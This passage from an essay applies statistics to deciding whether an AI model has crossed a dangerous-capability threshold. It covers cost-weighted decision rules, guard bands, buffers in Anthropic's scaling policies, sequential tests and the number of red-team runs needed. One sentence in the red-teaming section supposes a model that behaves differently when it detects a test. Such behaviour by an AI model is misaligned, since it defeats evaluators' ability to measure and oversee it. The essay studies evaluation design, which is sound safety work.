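Some thresholds, such as Anthropic's for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, don't correspond to any success rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold at a time when Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the unpublished evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". The assessors could not determine which interpretation to use by collecting more evidence of the same kind.

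The developer could remove the vagueness by choosing a number, without adding any tasks to the evaluation, but would then have to defend the choice. Whether the threshold should be 0.4 or 0.6 depends on how much harm would follow at each success rate and how much of it people will accept. The proxy error remains whichever number the developer picks.

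## The case that the decision can be made without knowing

A developer can respond sensibly to a model without knowing whether it has crossed the threshold. Model B's developer has to choose between keeping its present safeguards and adding stronger ones, and it can do either today. The success rate matters to this choice only if knowing it would change what the developer does. Some companies in this position have already switched on safeguards as a precaution.

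### Weighing the two errors

Let *q* be the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the model has crossed the threshold. If the developer adds safeguards, it has made a false alarm with probability 1 − *q*. If it doesn't, it has made a miss with probability *q*. Write C(false alarm) and C(miss) for the costs of the two errors, in any common unit. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

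*q* × C(miss) > (1 − *q*) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

*q* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The developer should then add the safeguards unless it is about 99 percent sure that the model has not crossed the threshold.

A confidence interval doesn't give *q*, so we need a prior. Suppose that before testing, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After Model B's 52 successes in 100 tasks, the probability that its success rate is above 0.5 is about 65 percent. That is far above 1 percent, so the developer should respond even though the Wilson interval left Model B undecided. Responding would be the better choice even if the two errors were equally bad.

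Even a developer that began by thinking a crossing unlikely may still need to turn the safeguards on. Suppose it had no view about how far above or below 0.5 the success rate lay. Model B's results would then nearly double the odds of a crossing, whatever they were before. If wrongly leaving the safeguards off is 100 times as bad as turning them on unnecessarily, the developer could leave them off only if it had put the chance of a crossing below about 1 in 190 before testing. Such a low estimate would be hard to defend for a model slightly better than a predecessor that was already near the threshold.

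The next table uses the uniform prior again and gives the lowest score that calls for a response:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Respond if *q* is above | Lowest score that triggers a response (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 51 |
| 10 | 9 percent | 44 |
| 100 | 1 percent | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 35 |

Treating a miss as ten times as bad lowers the trigger by only four to seven tasks. People who disagree sharply about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore still agree about most models, and the rule requires a response to Model B in every row. The rule is also easy to apply, because it only involves comparing two whole numbers.

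People disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and the developer is not a neutral judge, because missing a crossed threshold mostly harms other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would give misses too little weight relative to false alarms and respond too late.

### How many clean runs a cost ratio demands

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Here the quantity of interest is the harm rate, the share of attempts that succeed in doing so. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unacceptable rate such as 1 in 100 and an acceptable rate half as high, and asks how much a clean sheet (no harmful output at all) favours the acceptable one. The derivation goes as follows:

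1. Let *L* be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay. Deployment has the lower expected cost if the odds that the rate is unacceptable are at most 1/*L*. This is the cost rule again, since a probability of 1/101 is the same as odds of 1 to 100.
2. The odds after the evaluation are the odds before it, *O*, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a clean sheet at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate.
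3. A clean sheet therefore justifies deployment only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(*L* × *O*), which Kaur calls the evidence threshold.
4. For *n* independent runs and an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)ⁿ. If *L* is 100 and the odds begin even, the evidence threshold is 0.01, and the ratio gets that low after 915 runs.

For an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs at least 9,204 clean runs, and for 1 in 10,000, at least 92,097. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few for either rate.

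The cost ratio again has a modest effect. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 would increase the first figure from 915 to 1,372, whereas lowering the harm rate by a factor of ten multiplies the number of runs by ten. For rare harms, the amount of testing therefore depends far more on what rate is judged tolerable than on how bad a disaster is judged to be.

These figures assume that no run produces a harmful output. Each harmful output roughly doubles the odds that the rate is unacceptable, and the developer needs about 138 more harmless runs to offset it. A model with the acceptable harm rate of 1 in 200 would get through 915 runs without a harmful output only about 1 percent of the time, while a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 91 percent of the time. The test is therefore practical for models that are much safer than they need to be, but nearly useless for clearing one that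 is only just acceptable.

Skilled testers can get the same evidence with less testing. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team's campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against an unacceptable model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine, so three failures are stronger evidence than 915 clean prompts. But the campaigns must be independent, and a campaign of 100 prompts that build on one another counts as one trial. The developer also has to measure the 90 percent on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. If the new model behaves differently when it detects a test, each failed campaign lowers the odds by less than a factor of nine.

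### Guard bands and buffers

The scores that trigger a response in the first table are mostly below the threshold of 0.5. This deliberate gap is called a buffer, and engineers have long used the same method, which they call a guard band. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, defines a guard band as the interval between the limit on an item's true value and the limit on its measured value. Without a guard band, an item that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50 percent chance of being on the wrong side of it.

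For machine parts, the international standard ISO 14253-1 prescribes a default width for the band around a specification limit. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), which adopts the standard's text unchanged, sets the width at 1.65 times the standard uncertainty of the measurement, for 95 percent confidence. A supplier who wants to prove that a part meets the specification must measure it inside the limit by at least this width, and a customer who wants to prove that it fails must measure it outside by at least the same width. Neither can prove its case if the measurement falls in the "uncertainty zone" between.

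Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks and the threshold is 0.5. The standard error at the threshold is 0.05, so the guard band is 0.0825 wide. A developer that wants to show its model has not crossed the threshold needs a score of 41 or lower, and a regulator that wants to show it has crossed needs 59 or higher. Model B's score of 52 falls in between, so the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, the developer benefits from testing on more tasks, because this narrows the guard band. With 10,000 tasks, the band is less than 0.01 wide, and any score up to 4,917 clears the model.

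The cost rule gives a way to choose the width of the band. With a uniform prior, demanding 95 percent confidence amounts to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating a miss as 100 times as bad requires a band of about 2.33 standard errors, which makes the highest passing score 38, as in the first table.

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. OIML gives the example of police who must be 99.9 percent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h. If their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, they should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above. This makes sense when punishing an innocent driver is worse than letting a guilty one go. A developer that waits for clear evidence of a crossing before adding safeguards is following the same rule, although for a dangerous capability, missing a crossing is the worse error.

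Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a buffer in effective compute, roughly the compute that training would have taken without improvements in method. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase and aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the level of real concern. Suppose a model narrowly avoids triggering the tests at 1 unit of effective compute, and the danger would begin at 6. The next tests come at 4 units, so while the evaluators work, effective compute can grow by another factor of 1.5 before the danger begins. The buffer was mainly for growth between tests, which can take a model past a threshold even if every test is accurate.

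Anthropic chose a pass mark of 50 percent to turn the factor of six into a test result, and called it conservative. In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee explained that the company sometimes used "yellow line" for the score past which it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability, and "red line" for the capability itself. Another commenter objected that five tasks of the same kind as those defining the red line didn't clearly set a yellow line below it, though the policy's lenient rule for passing a task might have helped.

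Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold interval for compute but allowed six months of other improvements between full assessments instead of three. The company said the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. A passage of the new policy quoted under *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* lets a model keep its existing safeguards if it is "sufficiently below" the thresholds, which leaves the size of the buffer to judgement.

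### Whether a buffer only moves the line

One objection is that the buffer replaces one undecidable question with another, because if nobody can reliably tell whether a success rate is above 0.5, nobody can reliably tell whether it is above 0.385 either. Lamport (1984) makes a similar point in *Buridan's Principle* about a driver at a railway crossing who resolves to stop whenever he can't decide if it is safe to cross. This "merely pushes the decision back one level", because the driver still has to decide whether he can decide.

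The objection is mathematically correct. The chance of a response is a continuous function of the success rate at the new edge, just as it was at the old one, and the outcome for a model near that edge is close to a coin toss. But the developer doesn't need to know which side of 0.385 such a model is on, because a model near 0.385 is below the real threshold either way. If the developer adds safeguards, it has raised a false alarm, and if it doesn't, it has made no error.

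The next table compares responding when the model solves at least 51 of 100 tasks with responding when it solves at least 39. The losses are averages over many evaluations of the same model, where a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 100.

| Success rate | Error, responding at 51 | Average cost | Error, responding at 39 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1 percent (false alarm) | 0.01 | 54 percent (false alarm) | 0.54 |
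| 0.45 | 13 percent (false alarm) | 0.13 | 90 percent (false alarm) | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 38 percent (false alarm) | 0.38 | 98 percent (false alarm) | 0.98 |
| 0.51 | 46 percent (miss) | 46 | 0.6 percent (miss) | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 18 percent (miss) | 18 | 0.05 percent (miss) | 0.05 |

The buffered rule makes errors more often, and it is wrong nearly every time for a model at 0.49. But those errors do little harm, and the rule cuts the average loss at 0.51 from 46 to 0.6. A factory makes the same trade when it inspects parts with a guard band. In one of OIML's examples, 90 of every 100 resistors from a machine meet the specification. The inspection rejects 7 of the good resistors and accepts 1 of the 10 bad ones, so 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good. The guide describes this as a drawback that has to be accepted.

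I think this reply succeeds against the objection as stated, but it depends on conditions that a developer can't take for granted.

One assumption is that a false alarm does much less harm than a missed crossing. But needlessly withholding a model could also do serious harm if it left hospitals and power companies without a tool for finding flaws in their own software. As the ratio of the two harms approaches 1, the best buffer shrinks to nothing and the errors at its edge become as bad as those at the threshold.

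The buffer must also allow for all the uncertainty, but the one in the table allows only for sampling error. If better elicitation could add 0.12 to the success rate, a model at 0.385 might really be at 0.505, and an error that seemed minor would be a miss. Anthropic's 2023 policy acknowledged that nobody could yet establish an upper bound on a generative model's capabilities. A model can also pass through the whole buffer between two tests if it improves faster than the developer expected.

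Finally, the edge of the buffer must not move when a model reaches it. Under the 2023 policy, if a model triggered the tests before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the model was not close to dangerous and that the tests had been too conservative, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. Replacing the tests is reasonable if they were badly made, but the developer would be making this judgement just when a pause had become expensive. If it moved the edge up each time, the buffer would give no protection.

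### Safeguards that rise with the estimate

A developer can avoid a sharp cutoff by strengthening safeguards gradually as the estimated success rate rises. Suppose staff review none of the conversations on dangerous subjects at a score of 0.30, and the share they review rises steadily to all of them at 0.50. Each extra task completed out of 100 then adds 5 percentage points, so a model that completes 38 tasks has 40 percent of these conversations reviewed, and one that completes 39 has 45 percent. With a single trigger at 39, that one task would raise the share from zero to 100 percent.

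The prescribed response now varies continuously with the success rate, and continuous responses of this kind are computable even where a jump is not. A typical sampling error of 0.05 makes the reviewed share wrong by up to 25 percentage points, and testing on 10,000 tasks reduces that typical error to at most 2.5 points. More testing can bring the response as close as we like to the right one for every model, including one exactly at the threshold, which no amount of testing can do with a trigger.

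Whether a gradual response is also the cheapest depends on how costs grow. Let *s* be the strength of the safeguards, from 0 to 1, and suppose that they reduce the expected cost of a miss in proportion to their strength. If the cost of a false alarm also grows in proportion to *s*, the expected cost is

(1 − *q*) × C(false alarm) × *s* + *q* × C(miss) × (1 − *s*)

This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at one end. The developer should therefore apply either no safeguards or all of them, switching at the same cut-off as before.

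Safeguards often don't work like that, because the first ones tend to be cheap and the last ones painful. If we replace *s* with *s*² in the first term, the best strength becomes

*s* = *q* × C(miss) / (2 × (1 − *q*) × C(false alarm))

up to a maximum of 1. The best response now rises smoothly with *q*. With a miss 100 times as costly, it is at half strength when *q* is 1/101, exactly where the all-or-nothing rule would have switched, and at full strength when *q* reaches about 2 percent.

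The best strength rises steeply with the score, though. With the uniform prior and 100 tasks, it is 7 percent for a model that completes 35 tasks, 42 percent for 38, and 100 percent for 40. When a miss does this much harm, the gradual rule behaves much like a trigger, with partial strength only over a narrow range of scores. It would help more if the harm were milder or if the burden of the measures rose more sharply with their strength.

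Policies usually raise safeguards in steps. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively suggested setting the risk threshold for one of Anthropic's safety levels a hundred times lower than the threshold for the next. If the higher level began at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, the lower one would begin at 1 in a million. Chance can still decide which level a model near a threshold is assigned, but less depends on the result. Anthropic's May 2025 policy likewise described its approach to risk as "proportional", though it too used distinct levels.

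### Choices that are all or nothing

Some responses can't be partial. A developer can give a few customers access to a model first and add more later, but publishing half of the model's weights would be useless.

Lamport argues that no person or mechanism can be sure of making a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. The principle's name comes from an old puzzle about a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the bales are at positions 0 and 1 and the donkey starts at some point *x* from 0 to 1, its position after a given time is a continuous function of *x*, provided the laws of physics are continuous. A donkey that starts at either bale stays there. However much time we allow, the final position can't jump from 0 to 1 as *x* varies, so for some starting points the donkey is still between the bales when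 the time is up.

The donkey would be content with either bale but fails to choose, whereas in the statistical problem a developer with a fixed rule and 100 results always reaches a verdict, which may be wrong. Both problems arise from continuity, and Lamport describes the same two solutions, which are to accept a range of intermediate responses or to allow unlimited time.

The principle matters little for a developer that follows a written rule, because a count of 38 or 39 successes is discrete. Computers usually avoid the problem in a similar way, because their circuits only have to distinguish between two well-separated ranges of voltage. Even when a circuit receives a continuous signal, engineers can make the chance of indecision negligible by allowing a little extra time, since in a well-designed circuit that chance falls exponentially with the time allowed.

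The principle is more relevant when executives weigh all the evidence without a fixed score as a launch date approaches. Nobody has shown that a committee's chance of remaining undecided falls as reliably as a circuit's. What happens while the executives are undecided matters most. Lamport contrasts the railway crossing with a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road, who can pass on either side. The driver may hit the tree if he keeps his speed while deciding, but if he slows down and stops whenever he is undecided, he won't crash, though he may sit there for a long time.

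A developer that keeps a model's weights private until it has decided can still publish them later, though competitors may release similar models and thieves may steal the weights in the meantime. Once the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, so a missed crossing does more harm than it would if the developer could correct the mistake. The developer should therefore withhold the weights at a lower probability of a crossing than if publication were reversible.

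## How large the margin must be

In practice, the four views disagree about how wide the undecided band is. If a developer can narrow the band until hardly any model lands in it, the impossibility results will rarely matter. Otherwise, for a model near the threshold, the developer will often need a buffer or some other response that works without a verdict. The width depends mostly on how many separate tasks the developer can run, and much less on how sure it wants to be of the verdict.

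### Choosing the number of runs in advance

Suppose the developer has a known margin *m* and simply checks whether the score is above the threshold value. The verdict can be wrong only if the score differs from the success rate by *m* or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most e^(−2*nm*²) in each direction, and so at most twice that in total. To keep the total within a chosen error rate, we need

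2e^(−2*nm*²) ≤ error

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the number of runs:

*n* ≥ ln(2/error) / (2*m*²)

At an error rate of 5 percent, the numerator is ln 40, or about 3.69. The middle column of the table gives the results.

| Margin | Runs, if the margin is known | Runs, if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47 | 185 |
| 0.10 | 185 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,952 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 18,445 |
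| 0.01 | 18,445 | 73,778 |

The last column is for a developer with no guarantee about the margin. The model's true score may be very close to the threshold, so the developer has to put an interval around the measured score and check whether the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. With 738 runs, the interval extends 0.05 either way, so a model with a true score of 0.55 would clear a threshold of 0.5 only about half the time. Reaching a verdict on that model in 95 percent of evaluations takes an interval half as wide, which requires four times as many runs.

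Halving the margin *m* quadruples the number of runs needed, because chance errors partly cancel. After *n* runs, a model whose success rate is *m* above the threshold has about *nm* more successes than a model at the threshold would, while the random scatter in the number of successes is about √*n*/2. The ratio of the two is 2*m*√*n*. If *m* halves, √*n* has to double to keep this ratio the same, so *n* has to quadruple. Le Cam's bound shows that no other method of analyzing the results can avoid this increase.

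The required number of runs grows much more slowly as the error rate falls than as the margin shrinks, because the error rate appears only inside a logarithm. For a known margin of 0.05, reducing the error rate from 5 percent to one in a million raises the number of runs from 738 to 2,902. Halving the margin at the original error rate would take slightly more runs than that.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs, but more than necessary. For a threshold of 0.5 and a known margin of 0.05, exact calculation shows that the minimum for any rule with a fixed number of runs is about 270. For a margin of 0.01, it is about 6,760. These numbers are manageable for short quiz questions but infeasible for something like AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, which no model finished on fewer than 30 million tokens. At that length, 18,445 runs would use about 550 billion tokens.

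Solving the formula for the margin gives √(ln(2/error)/(2*n*)), the smallest known margin for which *n* runs are enough. With an error of 0.05, this is about 0.14 for 100 runs and 0.30 for 20, the number of questions in a tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain for which Bowyer and colleagues plot error bars.

### Wald's test and the indifference zone

A fixed number of runs wastes effort on models that are far from the threshold, since 30 successes in the first 32 runs would already make the answer plain. In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For a threshold of 0.5, it could work like this:

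1. Choose a success rate on each side of the threshold, such as 0.45 and 0.55. The range between them is the indifference zone, where the developer accepts either verdict.
2. Start with the number 1. After each success, multiply it by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. After each failure, divide it by the same amount. The result is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the runs so far would be at 0.55 than at 0.45.
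3. Stop with "crossed" if the ratio reaches 19, and with "not crossed" if it falls to 1/19. Otherwise, run another task.

The number 19 is 0.95/0.05, for error rates of 5 percent. Each failure here cancels one success, so the likelihood ratio depends only on the difference between the two counts, and it passes 19 when successes lead by 15. The earlier rule that stopped at a lead of ten was therefore a version of Wald's test.

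A model with a success rate of 0.55 needs 136 runs on average to get a verdict, about half as many as the best fixed-size test needs, and the verdict is wrong 4.7 percent of the time. A model at 0.7 needs about 38. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates uses fewer runs on average (recounted in Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, 2025). Their proof covers only the two success rates that the developer chose.

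Inside the indifference zone, the test still stops, but its verdict is unreliable. A model at 0.51 gets the verdict "not crossed" about 35 percent of the time, after an average of 219 runs. The developer needs a known margin to rule this out, because the output doesn't show whether the model is at 0.51 or 0.55.

The test can also be slow in the middle of the zone if the developer wants very low error rates. If both error rates are 0.1 percent, successes must outnumber failures by 35, or the reverse, which takes 1,225 runs on average for a model with a success rate of exactly 0.5. A fixed-size test with the same error rates at 0.45 and 0.55 needs only about 945 runs. Huffman (1980) addressed this by running two one-sided versions of Wald's test together, chosen so that the largest average number of runs, over all possible success rates, is close to the smallest achievable.

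### Tests that may never stop

A developer who doesn't know the margin can use a test of power one, which is allowed to run forever. Such a test is certain to stop if the success rate differs from the threshold, and has only a small chance of ever stopping if the two are equal. Burdick (1973), in *A Best Sequential Test for Symmetry*, credits Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins with introducing these tests for success-or-failure results. Genin and Kelly's test is a one-sided example, for verifying that a success rate is above the threshold.

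One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each run, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly *t*. If the rate is *t*, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units, by Ville's inequality (1939). If the rate is anything else, a suitable betting scheme makes the money grow without limit. The developer therefore stops when the gambler has 20 units and concludes that the success rate is on the same side of the threshold as the score.

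With a threshold of 0.5, the gambler can spread the initial unit evenly over all possible success rates. After *k* successes in *n* runs, the total is then

2ⁿ / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*))

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of orders in which *k* successes and *n* − *k* failures can occur. For Model A, with 70 successes out of 100, the gambler has about 427 units, far more than the 20 required. For Model B, with 52, only 0.13 units are left, so the developer has to keep running tasks.

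The number of runs a test needs depends on the model's actual margin above the threshold, which the developer never has to specify. Agrawal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average length of any test of power one, meaning a test that is certain to stop eventually if the model is above the threshold. If a model at or below 0.5 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever stopping the test, the average length is at least 36 runs for a model at 0.7, 598 for one at 0.55 and about 15,000 for one at 0.51.

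Closer still to the threshold, there is a further cost. Farrell proved in 1964 that as the margin *m* shrinks, the average length of such a test must at times grow at least in proportion to

(1/*m*²) × ln ln(1/*m*)

The first factor is the familiar quadrupling. The second comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far chance alone moves a score over an endless series of runs. If a model's true success rate is exactly 0.5, its score will keep returning to a distance of about √(ln ln *n* / (2*n*)) from 0.5, however large *n* becomes. A test must therefore stop only at a larger distance, or it would eventually stop for this model too.

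The double logarithm hardly matters in practice, because it rises only from 1.1 for a margin of 0.05 to 2.6 for a margin of one in a million. Robbins and David Siegmund built a test whose average length grows no faster than Farrell's limit requires, and analysed its length further in *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One* (1974). Agrawal and colleagues extend this to results that are scores between 0 and 1 instead of passes or fails, showing that similar tests exist and that a limit like Farrell's still applies.

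Farrell also showed that if a test keeps false alarms and misses to 5 percent each for every model on either side of the threshold *t*, it has at least a 90 percent chance of never stopping for a model exactly at *t*.

### Looking at the results after every run

Developers usually look at the score before an evaluation ends. If they compute an ordinary 95 percent interval after every run and stop the first time it excludes the threshold, the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds. If the threshold is 0.5, the interval will eventually exclude it even for a model whose success rate is exactly 0.5.

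A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true success rate. The developer can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and rely on the current interval. As Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) describe it in *Confidence Horizons*, an ordinary interval uses its whole allowance of error on a single sample size, while a confidence sequence spreads it over infinitely many.

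The simplest construction divides the allowance among the sample sizes, as Genin and Kelly's test does. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies it to claims about the internal workings of AI models. Betting produces narrower intervals. We have a separate gambler bet against each possible success rate, and the interval contains every rate whose gambler has not yet reached 20 units. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) develops this approach.

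The next table shows how far a score must be from 0.5 before each method gives a verdict.

| Runs | Ordinary interval, one look | Betting, a look after every run | Divided allowance, a look after every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

With the betting method, allowing unlimited looks at the results makes the undecided band a little under twice as wide at these sample sizes. Narrowing the band to its original width would take three or four times as many runs. But unlimited looks let the developer stop early on a model like Model A and save its budget for one like Model B.

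Most evaluations have a maximum budget, and a developer that fixes it in advance can recover some of the lost precision. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct intervals that hold only from a chosen number of runs up to a chosen multiple of that number. If the multiple is 1, the result is the ordinary interval, and as the multiple grows, the intervals widen towards those of a confidence sequence. The developer can also choose between a version that is narrower through most of that range and one that is narrower at the end. The guarantee is approximate and relies on a reasonably large number of runs before the developer first checks the results.

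A maximum budget also implies a margin. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) suggests calculating the success rate closest to the threshold that the test could detect by its last permitted run, and designing the test around that rate. A developer that can't name a known margin can at least state the smallest margin it could detect within its budget.

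Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) updates the interval after each benchmark question and stops once the estimate is accurate enough. It chooses the next question using predictions based on past results, but the guarantee holds even if those predictions are poor. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) continues until the whole interval lies on one side of the permitted hallucination rate, a stopping rule that would suit a capability threshold.

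Only two of these methods require a known margin. A developer that fixes the number of runs needs the margin to choose enough runs that it can trust a simple comparison of the score with the threshold. A developer using Wald's test needs the margin to choose the two success rates that the test compares. Tests of power one and confidence sequences work without assuming anything about the margin, but nobody can say beforehand when, or whether, they will lead to a decision.

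### Why more runs on the same tasks do not suffice

In every calculation so far, each run used a new task drawn at random from the pool, so the 738 runs in the table use 738 different tasks. Dangerous-capability tasks take experts a long time to write, so evaluators may want to write only 50 and run each one fifteen times.

This doesn't work, because the tasks themselves are a sample. A model may nearly always complete some of them and nearly always fail others, and a different 50 would have included more of one kind or the other. If there are *N* tasks with *R* runs each, the standard error of the score is

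√((*σ*² + *w*/*R*) / *N*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the model's success rates across tasks, and *w* is the average variance between runs on the same task. More runs per task shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first. If *σ* is 0.3, the standard error with 50 tasks can't fall below 0.3/√50, or about 0.042.

The next table assumes an average success rate of 0.5, which makes *w* 0.16.

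| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.071 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.046 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.043 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.022 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.007 |

Going from 10 runs of each task to 100 adds almost no precision. A developer that treated 5,000 runs on 50 tasks as 5,000 independent results would report a standard error of 0.007, when the true one is six times as large. Even with unlimited runs, 50 tasks would be too few for a known margin below about 0.07 at 5 percent error. For a margin of 0.05, the developer would need about 98 tasks if it could repeat each one without limit, or 270 tasks if it ran each one once.

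A standard deviation of 0.3 is plausible. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is 0.29, and Miller shows that in this case repeated runs can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Success rates on real tasks can cluster more towards 0 and 1. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent, and no model's by more than 23 percent.

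Zhou and colleagues also found that treating repeated runs as independent produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for judging performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models on the leaderboard were too close to separate. These figures come from one benchmark, with the models set to produce fairly predictable output. Repeated runs would be more useful with more random output or more problems of medium difficulty.

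Making the output less random doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions in which the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Removing all the randomness makes the model always right on the questions it usually got right and always wrong on the others. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions, which repetition can't reduce, triples. Reducing randomness also means testing a different version of the model from the one people will use.

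Different tasks can also overlap so much that they act like repeats. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Fifty attacks on the same simulated network would raise the same problem. Grouping related results before computing the error corrects for this. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does so by resampling whole groups instead of single results.

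Some repetition still makes sense when new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per task that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

*R* = √((*w*/*σ*²) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

In the example above, if a new task costs 100 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per task is about 13. But the gain in precision is modest, and Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs per task, mainly to estimate how much of the variation comes from the tasks, then spending the remaining money on new tasks.

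The people or models that grade the answers can add further error that more runs or tasks would not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed 141 items from a safety benchmark and attributed 43.8 percent of the variance to differences between three judges and less than 0.5 percent to the wording of prompts. Adding judges would have improved precision more than adding items. Tasks with an automatic check, such as whether an exploit works, mostly avoid this error.

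### How often a model lands in the band

How much the undecided band matters depends on how often models land in it. Suppose each release raises the success rate by *s*, and the band extends *m* on either side of the threshold. The band is then 2*m* wide, so on average 2*m*/*s* successive releases fall inside it.

With 100 tasks, *m* is about 0.10. If each release adds 0.10 to the success rate, the developer should expect about two undecided models in a row before one is clearly over the threshold. With 10,000 tasks, *m* is about 0.01 and the expected number is 0.2, so only one threshold in five would produce an undecided model. But if the proxy might be off by 0.10, the band must extend at least that far on either side of the threshold, and the developer should again expect about two undecided models, however many tasks it runs.

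Releasing models more often, with a smaller gain each time, increases the number of undecided cases without changing how long the uncertainty lasts. If the success rate rises by 0.3 a year, it takes eight months to pass through a band 0.2 wide. A developer might release two models in that time or six, and each would be an undecided case. This assumes steady progress, and a single large jump could skip the band entirely. A developer with several thresholds has to add up the expected number of undecided cases for each of them.

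I know of no count of how many model evaluations have ended this close to a threshold, but factories make a similar decision when they approve a production process. They often use an index called *C*pk, which is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. Under a common rule, the process passes if the index is at least 1.33. The factory estimates the index from a few dozen measurements, so the estimate varies by chance, as an evaluation score does.

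Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved that if a process's true capability index is exactly at the approval threshold of 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50 percent as the number of measurements grows. More measurements only narrow the range of true values for which the chance is close to 50 percent, and the width of that range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements. With 32 measurements, the probability of a wrong verdict is above 30 percent when the true index is within about 0.05 of the threshold.

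Jiang and Yang then examined 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. The estimated index was within 0.29 of the limit for 11.4 percent of them, and at a true distance of 0.29 the rule is right about 95 percent of the time. To see how stable the verdicts were, they resampled each dimension's measurements 5,000 times and applied the rule to each sample. For 7.84 percent of the dimensions, the less common verdict came up in more than a fifth of the samples. For at least half of the 880 dimensions, every sample gave the same verdict. Most decisions were easy, but near-limit cases were common enough to matter in a factory that approves hundreds of dimensions.

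In a second study, *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, Jiang and Yang (2026) analysed 1,000 dimensions and called a decision at the limit "effectively random". They also tested whether a factory could report a probability of failure instead of a verdict. For dimensions near the limit, probabilities from the usual standard-error formula differed by about 27 percentage points on average from benchmark probabilities, which came from resampling the same measurements. Standard recalibration reduced the difference to about 10 points. Because the benchmark relied on the same measurements, this tests consistency more than accuracy, but it suggests that a developer who reports a probability instead of a verdict should check that probability too.

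The 11.4 percent figure doesn't apply to AI models. A well-designed factory process can stay far from its limit for years, and most of those in the sample did. But a success rate that keeps rising from one model to the next will approach every threshold above it, and at least one model will fall inside the band unless the rate goes from below the band to above it in a single release.

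## Determinations made near a threshold in 2025 and 2026

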